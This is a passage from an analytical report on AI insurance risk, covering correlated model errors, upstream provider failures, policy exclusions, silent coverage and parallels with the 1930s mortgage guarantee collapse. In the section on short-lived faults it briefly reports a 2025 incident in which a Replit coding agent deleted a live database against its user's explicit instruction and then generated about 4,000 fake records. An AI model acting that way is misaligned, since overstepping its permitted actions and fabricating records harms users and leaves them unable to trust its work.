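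The report distinguishes concentration, where firms rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, designs or ways of making decisions are similar. Correlation is harder to detect because no service goes down. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), it may be noticed only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

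The framework has four zones, which depend on how well people understand a risk and how far the losses could spread:

| Zone | Kind of loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses with an understandable cause, which existing insurance can in principle cover |
| 2 | Losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision |
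| 4 | Systemic losses whose size and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance |

A provider outage would fit the second zone, and a chain reaction among agents would fit the fourth. Zurich expects risks to move between zones as firms use AI more and get better at controlling it.

The study is useful for showing what people at a large insurer worry about, but it is weak evidence of how likely these losses are. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees worked for the company that co-published it. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Experiments are needed to test whether models from different providers fail in the same ways.

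### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses existing results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, which Stanford University runs, it compares 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. The average pair picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the paper compares 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

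Using models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only slightly. Having the same developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on their mistakes by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

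These rates probably overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Test writers also make mistakes, so some answers marked wrong may be right, and a faulty answer key would make the best models appear to share an error.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for the fact that some wrong answers tempt many models. They gave questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, including the recent GPT-5.6, and ran each question five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took the cases in which at least one of the two was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then adjusted this rate for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model was wrong and how strongly the wrong answers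 attracted the other 36 models. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

To find out which pairs of models were likely to fail together, they also collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for how often each character appears, they used this to measure how differently two models generate text. The average shared-error score was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

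Diversity removed only about half of the excess shared errors. Similarity in meaning between responses did not predict shared errors, since the score was 0.141 for pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. An insurer therefore could not tell which customers' models were likely to fail together just by reading what the models wrote. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a firm that deliberately combines dissimilar models has fewer failures.

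Two smaller sets of results conflict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but forecasters can have correlated errors without sharing a flaw. If two of them sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

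In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, the error scores of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks. The weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Kim and colleagues used a different measure, so this result may not contradict their finding that better models are more alike. The error scores show how badly a model did on a task, but not which mistake it made. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

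Together, the experiments are strong evidence that models from different companies do not fail independently. They measure whether models fail on the same questions, but an insurer needs to know whether its customers will have losses in the same year. If a model misreads a rare kind of contract, and different firms encounter such contracts at different times, the claims will arrive gradually and the insurer can raise its prices. A common shock also requires an event that makes every model face the same hard question at once, such as a new fraud scheme, a change in tax law or a market crash.

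Shared errors can also matter when the same people deal with many firms. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which up to 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed that model's top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers' preferences had been unrelated. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal theory, in which a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off when all of them use it. Rejected applicants might sue all 20 employers, which could then claim on 20 liability policies even though no provider had an outage.

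In that example the trigger would probably be a court decision. Trout and colleagues list changes in the law as a separate source of accumulation, because one appeal ruling can make thousands of past decisions grounds for a lawsuit. They note that unexpected legal changes contributed to the near collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s. A technical flaw that has done unnoticed harm for years could therefore suddenly cause an insured loss.

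### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The closest real event to a bad update in a shared AI model is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. The cybersecurity company sent its customers a faulty update to their security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals that had no dealings with one another lost their systems on the same morning because they had all let one supplier update their machines automatically.

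CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet installed it but did not fix the ones that had. Technicians had to repair many of those by hand, and some companies were disrupted for several days.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud outages and helps insure against them, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to pay only 10 to 20% of this, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Both figures are early estimates, not totals of claims paid, and they leave out smaller firms and most companies outside the United States.

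The insured loss was so much lower mainly because large companies' policies often have deductibles of millions of dollars, and limits that are low compared with what a long outage costs. Waiting periods reduce the payout further. Some cyber policies also pay less, or nothing, when the cause is an accident at a supplier rather than an attack on the policyholder. As a result, these companies bore $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion of the loss themselves. The insurers' share was at most about 1% of what natural catastrophes cost them in 2025.

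The event leaves little doubt that one technical error can cause simultaneous losses across unrelated industries. It is less helpful for estimating what a defective AI model would cost. Recovery should be faster, because a provider can restore the previous version of a model on its own servers without sending anyone to repair customers' machines. But a defective model, unlike a crashed computer, may keep approving loans or sending payments until somebody notices. The losses would also include more liability claims, which depend on what happened to other people and can take years to settle.

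### Whether AI faults have led to mass claims

There is no well-documented case of an AI outage or a defect in a shared model leading to insurance claims from many firms. The closest is probably Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, made an early estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses. Most of the businesses affected by the outage would have had the same trouble even if they had used no AI.

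The lack of mass claims is only partly reassuring. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If a firm claimed on such a policy because its AI product had given bad advice, the insurer might well record an ordinary professional liability claim, so it could take some time for anyone to notice that a hundred such claims had the same cause.

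Past outages are also a poor guide to what the same outage would cost in a few years, because AI did less when they happened. If a firm uses a chatbot to draft emails, its staff can write them by hand during an outage, and may catch mistakes in the drafts when the chatbot is working. But business spending on the leading models more than quadrupled in 2025, and firms are giving agents authority to buy goods, move money and alter software without asking first.

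### A shared flaw that harms only some users

One might object that few faults harm everybody. A model that mishandles very long documents is no problem for a firm that only submits short ones, and even a firm that receives a wrong answer may catch it in time. The number of claims from a shared fault is:

N × s × h × c

Here N is the number of policies, s is the share of policyholders who use the faulty component, h is the share of that group who suffer harm, and c is the share of harmed policyholders whose policies pay. Market concentration affects only s.

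Suppose three providers split 80% of the insurer's 10,000 policyholders equally, so about 2,700 use the provider with the fault. The insurer can pay 126 claims of $1 million each and already has its usual 100 claims. The table shows what happens as h × c, the share of that provider's customers with a valid claim, rises.

| Share of the provider's customers with a valid claim | Extra claims | Total claims | Share of total the insurer can pay |
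|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 103 | 100% |
| 1% | 27 | 127 | 99% |
| 10% | 270 | 370 | 34% |
| 50% | 1,350 | 1,450 | 9% |

A fault that harms only 1% of one provider's customers is enough to use up this insurer's capital. Real insurers hold more capital than the minimum needed for independent claims, so they could withstand a fault that harms more customers. But the objection matters only if valid claims are very rare among the firms that use the faulty model.

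A fault that affects few requests can also reach many customers. If 0.8% of answers are bad, as in the early weeks of the Claude routing fault, and bad answers occur at random, a customer who makes 100 requests has a 55% chance of receiving at least one. The real fault was less evenly spread, and most of the bad answers presumably did no lasting harm. Because partial failures look like scattered bad luck, an insurer may sell many more policies before it recognises the shared cause.

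### A fault that lasts only hours

Speed of repair matters most in an outage. If a provider restores its service within six hours, most customers will still be inside the waiting period and insurers will pay very little. Customers may together lose a lot of money, but an outage this short could not ruin an insurer.

A defective model can do insured harm much faster, particularly if agents act on its output. Suppose that each of the provider's 2,700 customers has an agent that makes 100 payments an hour, and that a bad update causes the agents to send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. In six hours they would misdirect about 160 payments. Most would probably be too small to claim for or could be recovered by the bank. Other actions are harder to undo. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes, then generated about 4,000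 fake records. This affected one customer, but a bad update could in principle cause the same behaviour at many firms before the provider withdrew it.

A quick repair may come too late to prevent losses from an attack. Once a thief has copied a company's customer records, fixing the flaw does not undo the theft, and the company still has to notify its customers, pay lawyers and perhaps compensate those affected. A prepared attacker could steal records from many companies within hours.

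Trout and colleagues are probably right that rapid repair makes AI less likely to produce something like the asbestos claims, in which harm built up unseen for decades. But the frequent updates that fix old faults can also introduce new ones. The GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's outage in June 2025 and the CrowdStrike crash all began with an update.

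## How AI insurance can fail: insolvent insurers or withdrawn cover

Premise 4 is that AI insurers are exposed to a technical fault that produces many claims at once and lack the funds to pay them. They could become insolvent, having promised more than they can pay, as the mortgage guarantee companies did. Customers would find this out after their losses. Insurers that foresee such a fault could instead exclude it from their policies, in which case they would survive but their customers would bear the losses.

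Only insolvency would repeat what happened in 1933. If every insurer withdrew cover, insurers would no longer be exposed, so premise 4 would be false, but their customers would still be unprotected. American insurers similarly cut back terrorism cover after September 2001. There were signs of both problems in 2026. Many insurers got permission to exclude AI losses, while most of the AI risk they carried was still in older policies that do not mention AI.

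### Whether an upstream failure is insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them into six and apply them to a failure at a foundation model provider:

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Nobody can predict the date of a failure, and policyholders do not choose it |
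| The insurer can estimate how likely and how large losses are | Partly | Providers publish accounts of past incidents, but the record is thin |
| Losses are independent | No | All customers of the failed model can have losses at once |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | No | The number of customers is large and growing |
| The premium is acceptable to both sides | No | A premium that paid for the worst case would be more than customers would accept |
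| Policyholders do not cause losses on purpose or through carelessness | Yes | They do not control the provider |

Leung and colleagues consider the lack of independence and the unaffordable premium the decisive problems. Their claim that the loss has no limit is weaker, at least for a single insurer, which chooses how many policies to sell and how much each can pay. The insurer in the worked example, with 10,000 policies of $1 million, can never owe more than $10 billion. Its difficulty is that keeping billions of dollars available costs $40,000 to $50,000 per policy each year. The premium is unaffordable because the losses are correlated, so the two decisive problems are closely related.

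Hurricane losses are also correlated, but insurers can measure a storm's strength. Leung and colleagues point out that a fault in a model has no comparable scale of severity. It may also have no geographic boundary. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that such flaws could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time.

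Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) apply Berliner's nine criteria to generative AI as a whole in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. Five of the criteria are actuarial: whether losses are random, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and whether customers know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The other four are whether premiums are adequate, whether limits are acceptable, whether the cover is consistent with public policy, and whether it is consistent with the law. Jia and colleagues conclude that generative AI violates some of the actuarial criteria under traditional insurance models, though they stress that these judgments are subjective.

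They warn that AI losses are more correlated than traditional ones and can affect several kinds of insurance at once, though they don't list independence as a separate criterion. Many of their other concerns apply just as much to isolated failures. For instance, a firm with insurance may take less care over its AI systems, and the firms with the riskiest systems may be the most eager to buy it.

The two assessments agree about shared failures but differ about ordinary ones. Leung and colleagues think that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) meet all six criteria, since one firm's bad answer is usually unrelated to another's. If they are right, insurers could cover most AI mistakes and exclude only upstream failures. The Geneva Association's assessment gives insurers more reason to be cautious about AI in general, although it expects the risks to become more insurable over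 time.

The association also commissioned a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues themselves found this willingness surprisingly high. Even if the answers are accurate, a 10% increase for a firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance would add only $10,000. That would pay for the expected claims in the worked example but not the capital.

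### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues assessed the market as of spring 2026 by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 kinds of insurance and exclusion: 14 products that name AI, six ordinary types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports.

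They found no public position, or no connection between the threat and the product, in 969 cases. Insurers expressly offered cover for the threat in 53% of the other 461 cases, excluded it in 20%, and had policies that neither clearly covered nor excluded it in 28%.

These percentages are based on public statements, not paid claims. If an insurer's website said that a product covered hallucinations, the coders counted hallucinations as covered, even though the contract might be narrower. Leung and colleagues therefore treat 53% as an upper bound. The percentages also don't account for how many customers each product has. Standard cyber insurance, which many of the largest insurers sell, counts as one product out of 26, the same as a policy from a new specialist firm.

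A companion study compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, which was the most common recent threat.

No product in the matrix publicly offers to cover the combined losses from a failure at a model provider. But insurers could still have to pay many of those losses through individual customers' policies. A bad model update would cause hallucinations, data leaks or agent mistakes for policyholders, and some products expressly cover all three. Unless a policy excludes mistakes that began with the provider, it covers part of the losses from the provider's failure.

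### Exclusions that insurers have filed and adopted

American insurers base most general liability policies on standard forms from a subsidiary of Verisk. In January 2026, the subsidiary introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Some insurers have also filed their own exclusions.

| Exclusion | Losses it removes | Status |
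|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI | Available since January 2026; insurers choose whether to use it |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury | Same |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI, in cover for products and completed work | Same |
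| W. R. Berkley | Claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including professional mistakes and lawsuits against company directors | Filed in late 2025 |
| AIG | Claims involving generative AI | Filed; AIG says it has no current plans to use it |
| Great American | AI claims; the exact wording is not always public | Filed in 2025 or 2026 |

More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and most of them want to use Verisk's forms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites an April news story reporting that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer still has to add it to each customer's policy, usually at renewal. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the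 filings were probably a prelude to adoption, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an exclusion.

The Verisk forms would also leave insurers exposed to much of the risk because they apply only to general liability insurance. An upstream failure would probably cause mainly lost income, bad professional advice and stolen data, which firms insure against under cyber and professional liability policies. Berkley's exclusion goes further by applying to professional liability. Verisk confirmed in July that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

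None of the exclusions in the table is specific to upstream failures. Trout and colleagues recommend adding such an exclusion because they consider losses from failures at model providers uninsurable for now. Leung and colleagues predicted that insurers would start experimenting with exclusions of this kind, or with caps on the combined losses from one event.

Excluding provider failures from cover would not remove all correlated losses, since models from different companies can make the same mistake. Insurers may also still be exposed to provider failures. In November 2026 Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Aon would have had less reason to do so if insurers had already excluded such failures.

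### Policies that expressly cover AI

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by changing the wording of existing policies and offering selected products, according to an Aon study described in TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*. Cover that explicitly includes AI risks remains small. The specialist firm Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly obtained $300 million of cover for its own AI risks by October 2025. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

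Some products avoid part of the shared risk by restricting who can buy them or what they cover. An AI extension to AXA XL's cyber policy is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies' guarantees that an AI system will perform to an agreed standard. Each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports from the companies could help Munich Re notice when several systems begin to fail together.

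Even with these limits, an insurer that sold 100 policies of $50 million each could owe $5 billion. Armilla and some of its competitors sell policies on behalf of other insurers, which provide the money for claims. A firm that appears small could therefore create losses for a much larger one.

There is little evidence about how these products would perform in a bad year. When Leung and colleagues did their research, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had sold AI cover for less than two years, and none of the products had a published claims record detailed enough to show how losses develop. Even a good record would prove little about rare events, since surety companies had nearly twenty good years covering bank deposits before the losses of the 1930s.

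### Silent coverage

Silent coverage could still lead to insolvency because an insurer may not know it has the exposure. It might cover hundreds of accountants who use the same AI model, but if it has never asked which model they use, it cannot charge for the shared risk or hold capital against it.

Insurers have already had this problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, and some claimed on property policies that did not clearly address cyberattacks. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion in claims until they settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers do business, began requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

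There is good evidence that silent coverage of AI is common. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026) also describes most insurers as silent on AI. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Their beliefs do not determine what the policies cover, but they suggest that many firms would claim.

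Insurers also seem to know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little information about AI when they sold policies. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported having mature rules governing autonomous agents. These last two surveys covered different questions, so the second doesn't prove the underwriters wrong, but it gives some reason to doubt them.

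Baiju Devani of Armilla, who co-wrote a report with the broker Lockton, sees a growing gap between what insurers intend to cover and what they actually cover. Armilla sells AI insurance and would benefit if customers stopped relying on older policies. But Chubb, a large insurer that sells many of those policies, raises the related concern that one AI incident can trigger cyber, crime, general liability and several other policies at once. An insurer that counted its exposure under only one type of policy could badly underestimate its total.

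A table in the Geneva Association's report, adapted from a 2023 Aon document, seems to contradict the evidence for silent coverage. It shows whether eight types of insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS treats this as evidence that insurers are retreating, but the table predates Verisk's exclusions, and many of the gaps are ordinary divisions between types of insurance. Nobody expects employment insurance to cover a patent dispute, for example, and a loss excluded from seven types of policy can still be covered by the eighth.

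Whether silent policies would pay for AI losses is less certain. Some cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user". If this means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a company's own AI agent. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction. That case was not about AI, but it shows that a policy's silence does not guarantee cover. If courts decided AI cases the same way, insurers would avoid the losses, and customers would discover only after a loss that they had no cover.

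Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic, predicting in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies already cover AI liability. They expect affirmative AI coverage to develop like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Existing policies may well handle isolated AI claims. But because these policies cover AI, their insurers are also exposed to an upstream failure, and the coverage does not show whether they can pay for one.

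The main unknown is how much money is at stake. The 90% figure is a share of insurers' exposure to AI agents, not a dollar amount. No public source gives all the information needed to judge the danger of insolvency: how many policies depend on each provider, how much those policies could pay, and how much capital their insurers have.

Existing evidence supports the first half of premise 4, that insurers are exposed to a shared failure, but does not establish that they lack the funds to pay for it. The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers an estimated $1.08 billion at most for the large companies studied, an amount the industry could easily afford. A longer failure that also led to lawsuits could cost far more. Insolvency is most plausible for an insurer that has sold cover to many similar firms without knowing that they use the same model.

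### How an upstream exclusion changes the worked example

Suppose the shared event in the worked example is a failure at a model provider. It has a 1% chance each year of adding 5,000 claims to the usual 50. The insurer could cover this failure while holding only enough money for independent losses, exclude it, or cover it and hold enough capital to pay the claims.

| | Covered without enough capital | Excluded | Covered with enough capital |
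|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per policy each year | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total capital | $26 million | $19 million | $4.95 billion |
| Insurer pays if the event happens | $126 million | $50 million | $5.05 billion |
| Policyholders bear | $4.92 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Does the insurer survive? | No | Yes | Barely |

The exclusion shifts about 5,000 claims, worth $5 billion, from the insurer to its policyholders. They would lose almost as much if the insurer covered the event and then went bankrupt. But with the exclusion, their premiums are roughly half as high, everyone can know about the gap beforehand, and the 50 customers with ordinary claims are paid in full. In a bankruptcy, those 50 would also receive only about two and a half cents on the dollar.

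Policyholders would probably recover little from the AI provider that caused the failure. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other providers offer similar terms. A firm that paid $50,000 over that period could therefore recover at most $50,000 of a $1 million loss. Several providers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but not against most other losses.

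The exclusion also has to work almost perfectly. After paying ordinary claims from its premiums, the insurer has $19 million left, enough to pay 19 of the 5,000 upstream claims. American courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would run out of money if it failed to do so for just 20 of those claims, or 0.4%. Real insurers have more capital than this, but they could still fail if they relied on an exclusion that courts interpreted narrowly.

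### The dispute over broad exclusions

Some of the strongest opposition to broad AI exclusions comes from brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He added that there had been very few AI claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often just a new element in a familiar risk, and that insurers will be unable to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

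Berkley's exclusion applies to any "alleged" use of AI. An engineering firm might use AI to draft part of a report and then make an unrelated mistake in its calculations. CSIS argues that a client suing the firm could remove the firm's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Marsh has a commercial interest in keeping cover available, but its objection is reasonable. As AI becomes part of ordinary office software, a broad exclusion could remove much of the protection that professional liability insurance is supposed to provide.

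Insurers say they cannot price a risk with so little history and so much potential for simultaneous losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in a filing and predicted that claims would probably increase. The small number of claims so far offers little reassurance, because a shock that hits many policyholders at once would be rare.

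This is a good argument for excluding upstream failures, but not for excluding every loss that involves AI. The insurer could cover the 50 ordinary claims a year with just $19 million of capital, and a broad exclusion would remove that cover too. The best defence of broad wording is that it is easier to apply. With a narrow exclusion, the insurer has to trace each loss to a fault at the provider, while Berkley's wording only requires it to show that someone used AI or was accused of using it.

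Some insurers still cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy limit. In the worked example, a cap of $100,000 on each upstream claim would reduce the cost of the shared event from $5 billion to $500 million. Each policyholder's expected loss under that part of the policy would be $500 a year, but the capital to support it would still cost about $4,000 to $5,000. The cap makes the event easier for the insurer to survive, but it does not make each dollar of cover cheaper.

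## Which features of the 1930s case apply to AI insurance

Like the mortgage guarantee companies of the 1930s, today's AI insurers promise to pay many customers who could suffer losses at the same time for the same reason. But the two kinds of insurer differ in what they promise, how long the promise lasts and what other business they have. Some of these differences make AI easier to insure than mortgages were, and others make it harder.

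| Feature of the 1930s case | Does it apply to AI insurance? | Effect on insuring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good years concealed a shared risk | Partly; the record is short and many insurers are already worried | Easier |
| Rapid growth before a severe test | Yes, and exposure can grow without new sales | Harder |
| Competition loosened standards | Seen in cyber insurance, not yet shown for AI | Unclear |
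| Guarantors made the loans they insured | No, but AI insurers know less about what they insure | Mixed |
| Promises lasted years and covered the full principal | No; most policies last a year and have limits | Easier |
| The insurer could sell a property after paying | No | Harder |
| Investors demanded their principal | No | Easier |
| Foreclosures led to more defaults | Only weakly | Easier |
| The shock lasted for years, and nobody planned it | No; repairs are fast, but so are deliberate attacks | Mixed |
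| A missed payment was enough for a claim | Not for liability cover, where fault usually matters | Mixed |
| One city and one line of business | No for large insurers, partly for specialists | Easier |
| No rule tied capital to guarantees | No, but current rules need an estimate nobody has | Easier |

### Good years, growth and competition

By 1929 the guarantors had decades of good results. Snowden describes a Brookings Institution study from that year that noted some concerns about the new mortgage products but found no general cause for alarm. Its main criticism was that mortgage rates still varied too much between regions.

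AI insurers have had few large claims so far, but they are much less confident than the guarantors were. CSIS reports that the boards of firms that manage business at Lloyd's rank AI second only to geopolitics among their risks. An insurer that expects a common shock can limit its exposure in advance, which few guarantors did. The guarantors drew false confidence from their long record, while the specialist AI insurers have less than two years of results to draw on. AI insurers would resemble the guarantors more if another ten quiet years persuaded them that they had been too cautious.

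Rapid growth is a closer match between the two cases. American home mortgage debt more than tripled, from $9 billion in 1921 to $30 billion in 1929, and business spending on the leading AI models more than quadrupled in 2025 alone. In a Lloyd's survey that CSIS cites, 86% of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two or three years.

The guarantors took on more risk only when they sold a new guarantee. A professional liability insurer takes on more whenever an existing client starts to rely on AI, and it may not find out until the policy is renewed. The risk can also change during the year as AI agents improve. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that pace, a policy priced in January would cover agents capable of tasks eight times as long by the following January.

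Nobody has yet shown that AI insurers are cutting prices or relaxing standards to win customers, as mortgage insurers did before 2007. The best evidence that they might comes from cyber insurance. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on improving their customers' security. It also found that the insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share.

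This is relevant because much of the silent coverage of AI is in cyber policies. The many requests to exclude AI from general liability policies suggest that general liability insurers are becoming stricter. But Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. It is therefore reasonable to worry about loosening among cyber and specialist insurers, though it has not been established.

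Voluntary standards may not help much with shared failures. After several real estate bonds defaulted in 1926, the major sellers adopted codes of conduct, and in 1928 they issued the second-largest volume of bonds of the decade. The codes may have improved individual bonds, but they could not stop a general fall in rents. Similarly, an audit of a company's AI agents can check whether the company supervises them properly, but not how many of the insurer's other customers use the same model. Insurers could even create a new shared risk if they require every customer to install the same safety product, as the CrowdStrike outage, which began with security software, illustrates.

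### Insurers that do not make what they insure

Guarantee companies earned fees by making loans, so they had a reason to approve bad ones. AI insurers do not usually build or sell the models their customers use, so they do not usually face the most direct version of this conflict.

AI insurance still has a weaker version of the incentive problem that arises when lenders sell their loans. Leung and colleagues find that managing general agents, which sell policies backed by insurers, dominate the market for cover that names AI. These agents typically earn a commission on each premium, so they can profit from a policy that loses money for the insurer. Many contracts reduce this incentive by tying part of the commission to results, and there is no evidence so far that the arrangement has led AI insurers to accept bad risks.

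AI insurers are also less able to inspect what they insure. A guarantee company could send an appraiser to look at the building and ask what the tenants paid. An AI insurer often does not know which model its customer uses, and may be unable to test it even if it does. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers cannot properly evaluate the most advanced models. Developers restrict access to some of them, and the models now score too highly on public tests for the results to distinguish between them. This leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The guarantors' appraisals were bad largely because the companies wanted them to be. Honest appraisals were possible, whereas even an honest AI underwriter may have to guess.

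### One-year policies with limits

Most of the guaranteed mortgages ran for three to five years, and the guarantor was responsible for all of the principal. AI policies usually last one year and have a limit. An insurer that discovers a common weakness can change the terms for half of its customers within six months and for all of them within a year, if its policies renew evenly through the year. The guarantors had no such option once they had sold a guarantee. Annual renewal therefore protects insurers well against a risk that grows gradually, but not against a fault that causes its damage in an afternoon.

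The liability can also last much longer than the policy. Cyber and professional liability policies usually cover claims that customers report during the policy year, but general liability policies usually cover injuries and damage that happen during the year, even if the lawsuit comes much later. Suppose a model causes unnoticed harm from 2025 to 2027. In 2030, one customer could claim on all three years' general liability policies, so a limit of $1 million a year could cost the insurer $3 million. If the insurer added an AI exclusion in 2027, it would still be exposed to claims on the 2025 and 2026 policies.

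Policy limits are also a poor guide to whether an insurer can pay. In 1932 the guarantors had promised about $15 for every dollar of capital. The insurer in the worked example, with 10,000 policies of $1 million and $26 million of capital, has promised up to $385 for every dollar. That ratio is normal for independent risks because few policyholders claim. But this insurer fails if more than 1.26% of its policyholders claim their full limits in one year. The guarantors could have survived defaults on about 13% of the principal they guaranteed if they had recovered half of each bad loan.

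### What the insurer recovers after paying

A guarantor that paid an investor got a claim on a building, which was probably worth about half of the loan even in the Depression. A liability insurer that pays out gets only the customer's right to pursue whoever else was responsible.

An insurer's right to recover a claim from an AI provider that fails may be worth little, because standard contracts cap the provider's liability at a year's fees. If those fees come to 5% of the claim, the insurer bears the other 95%, which is 1.9 times what an insurer that recovers half would bear.

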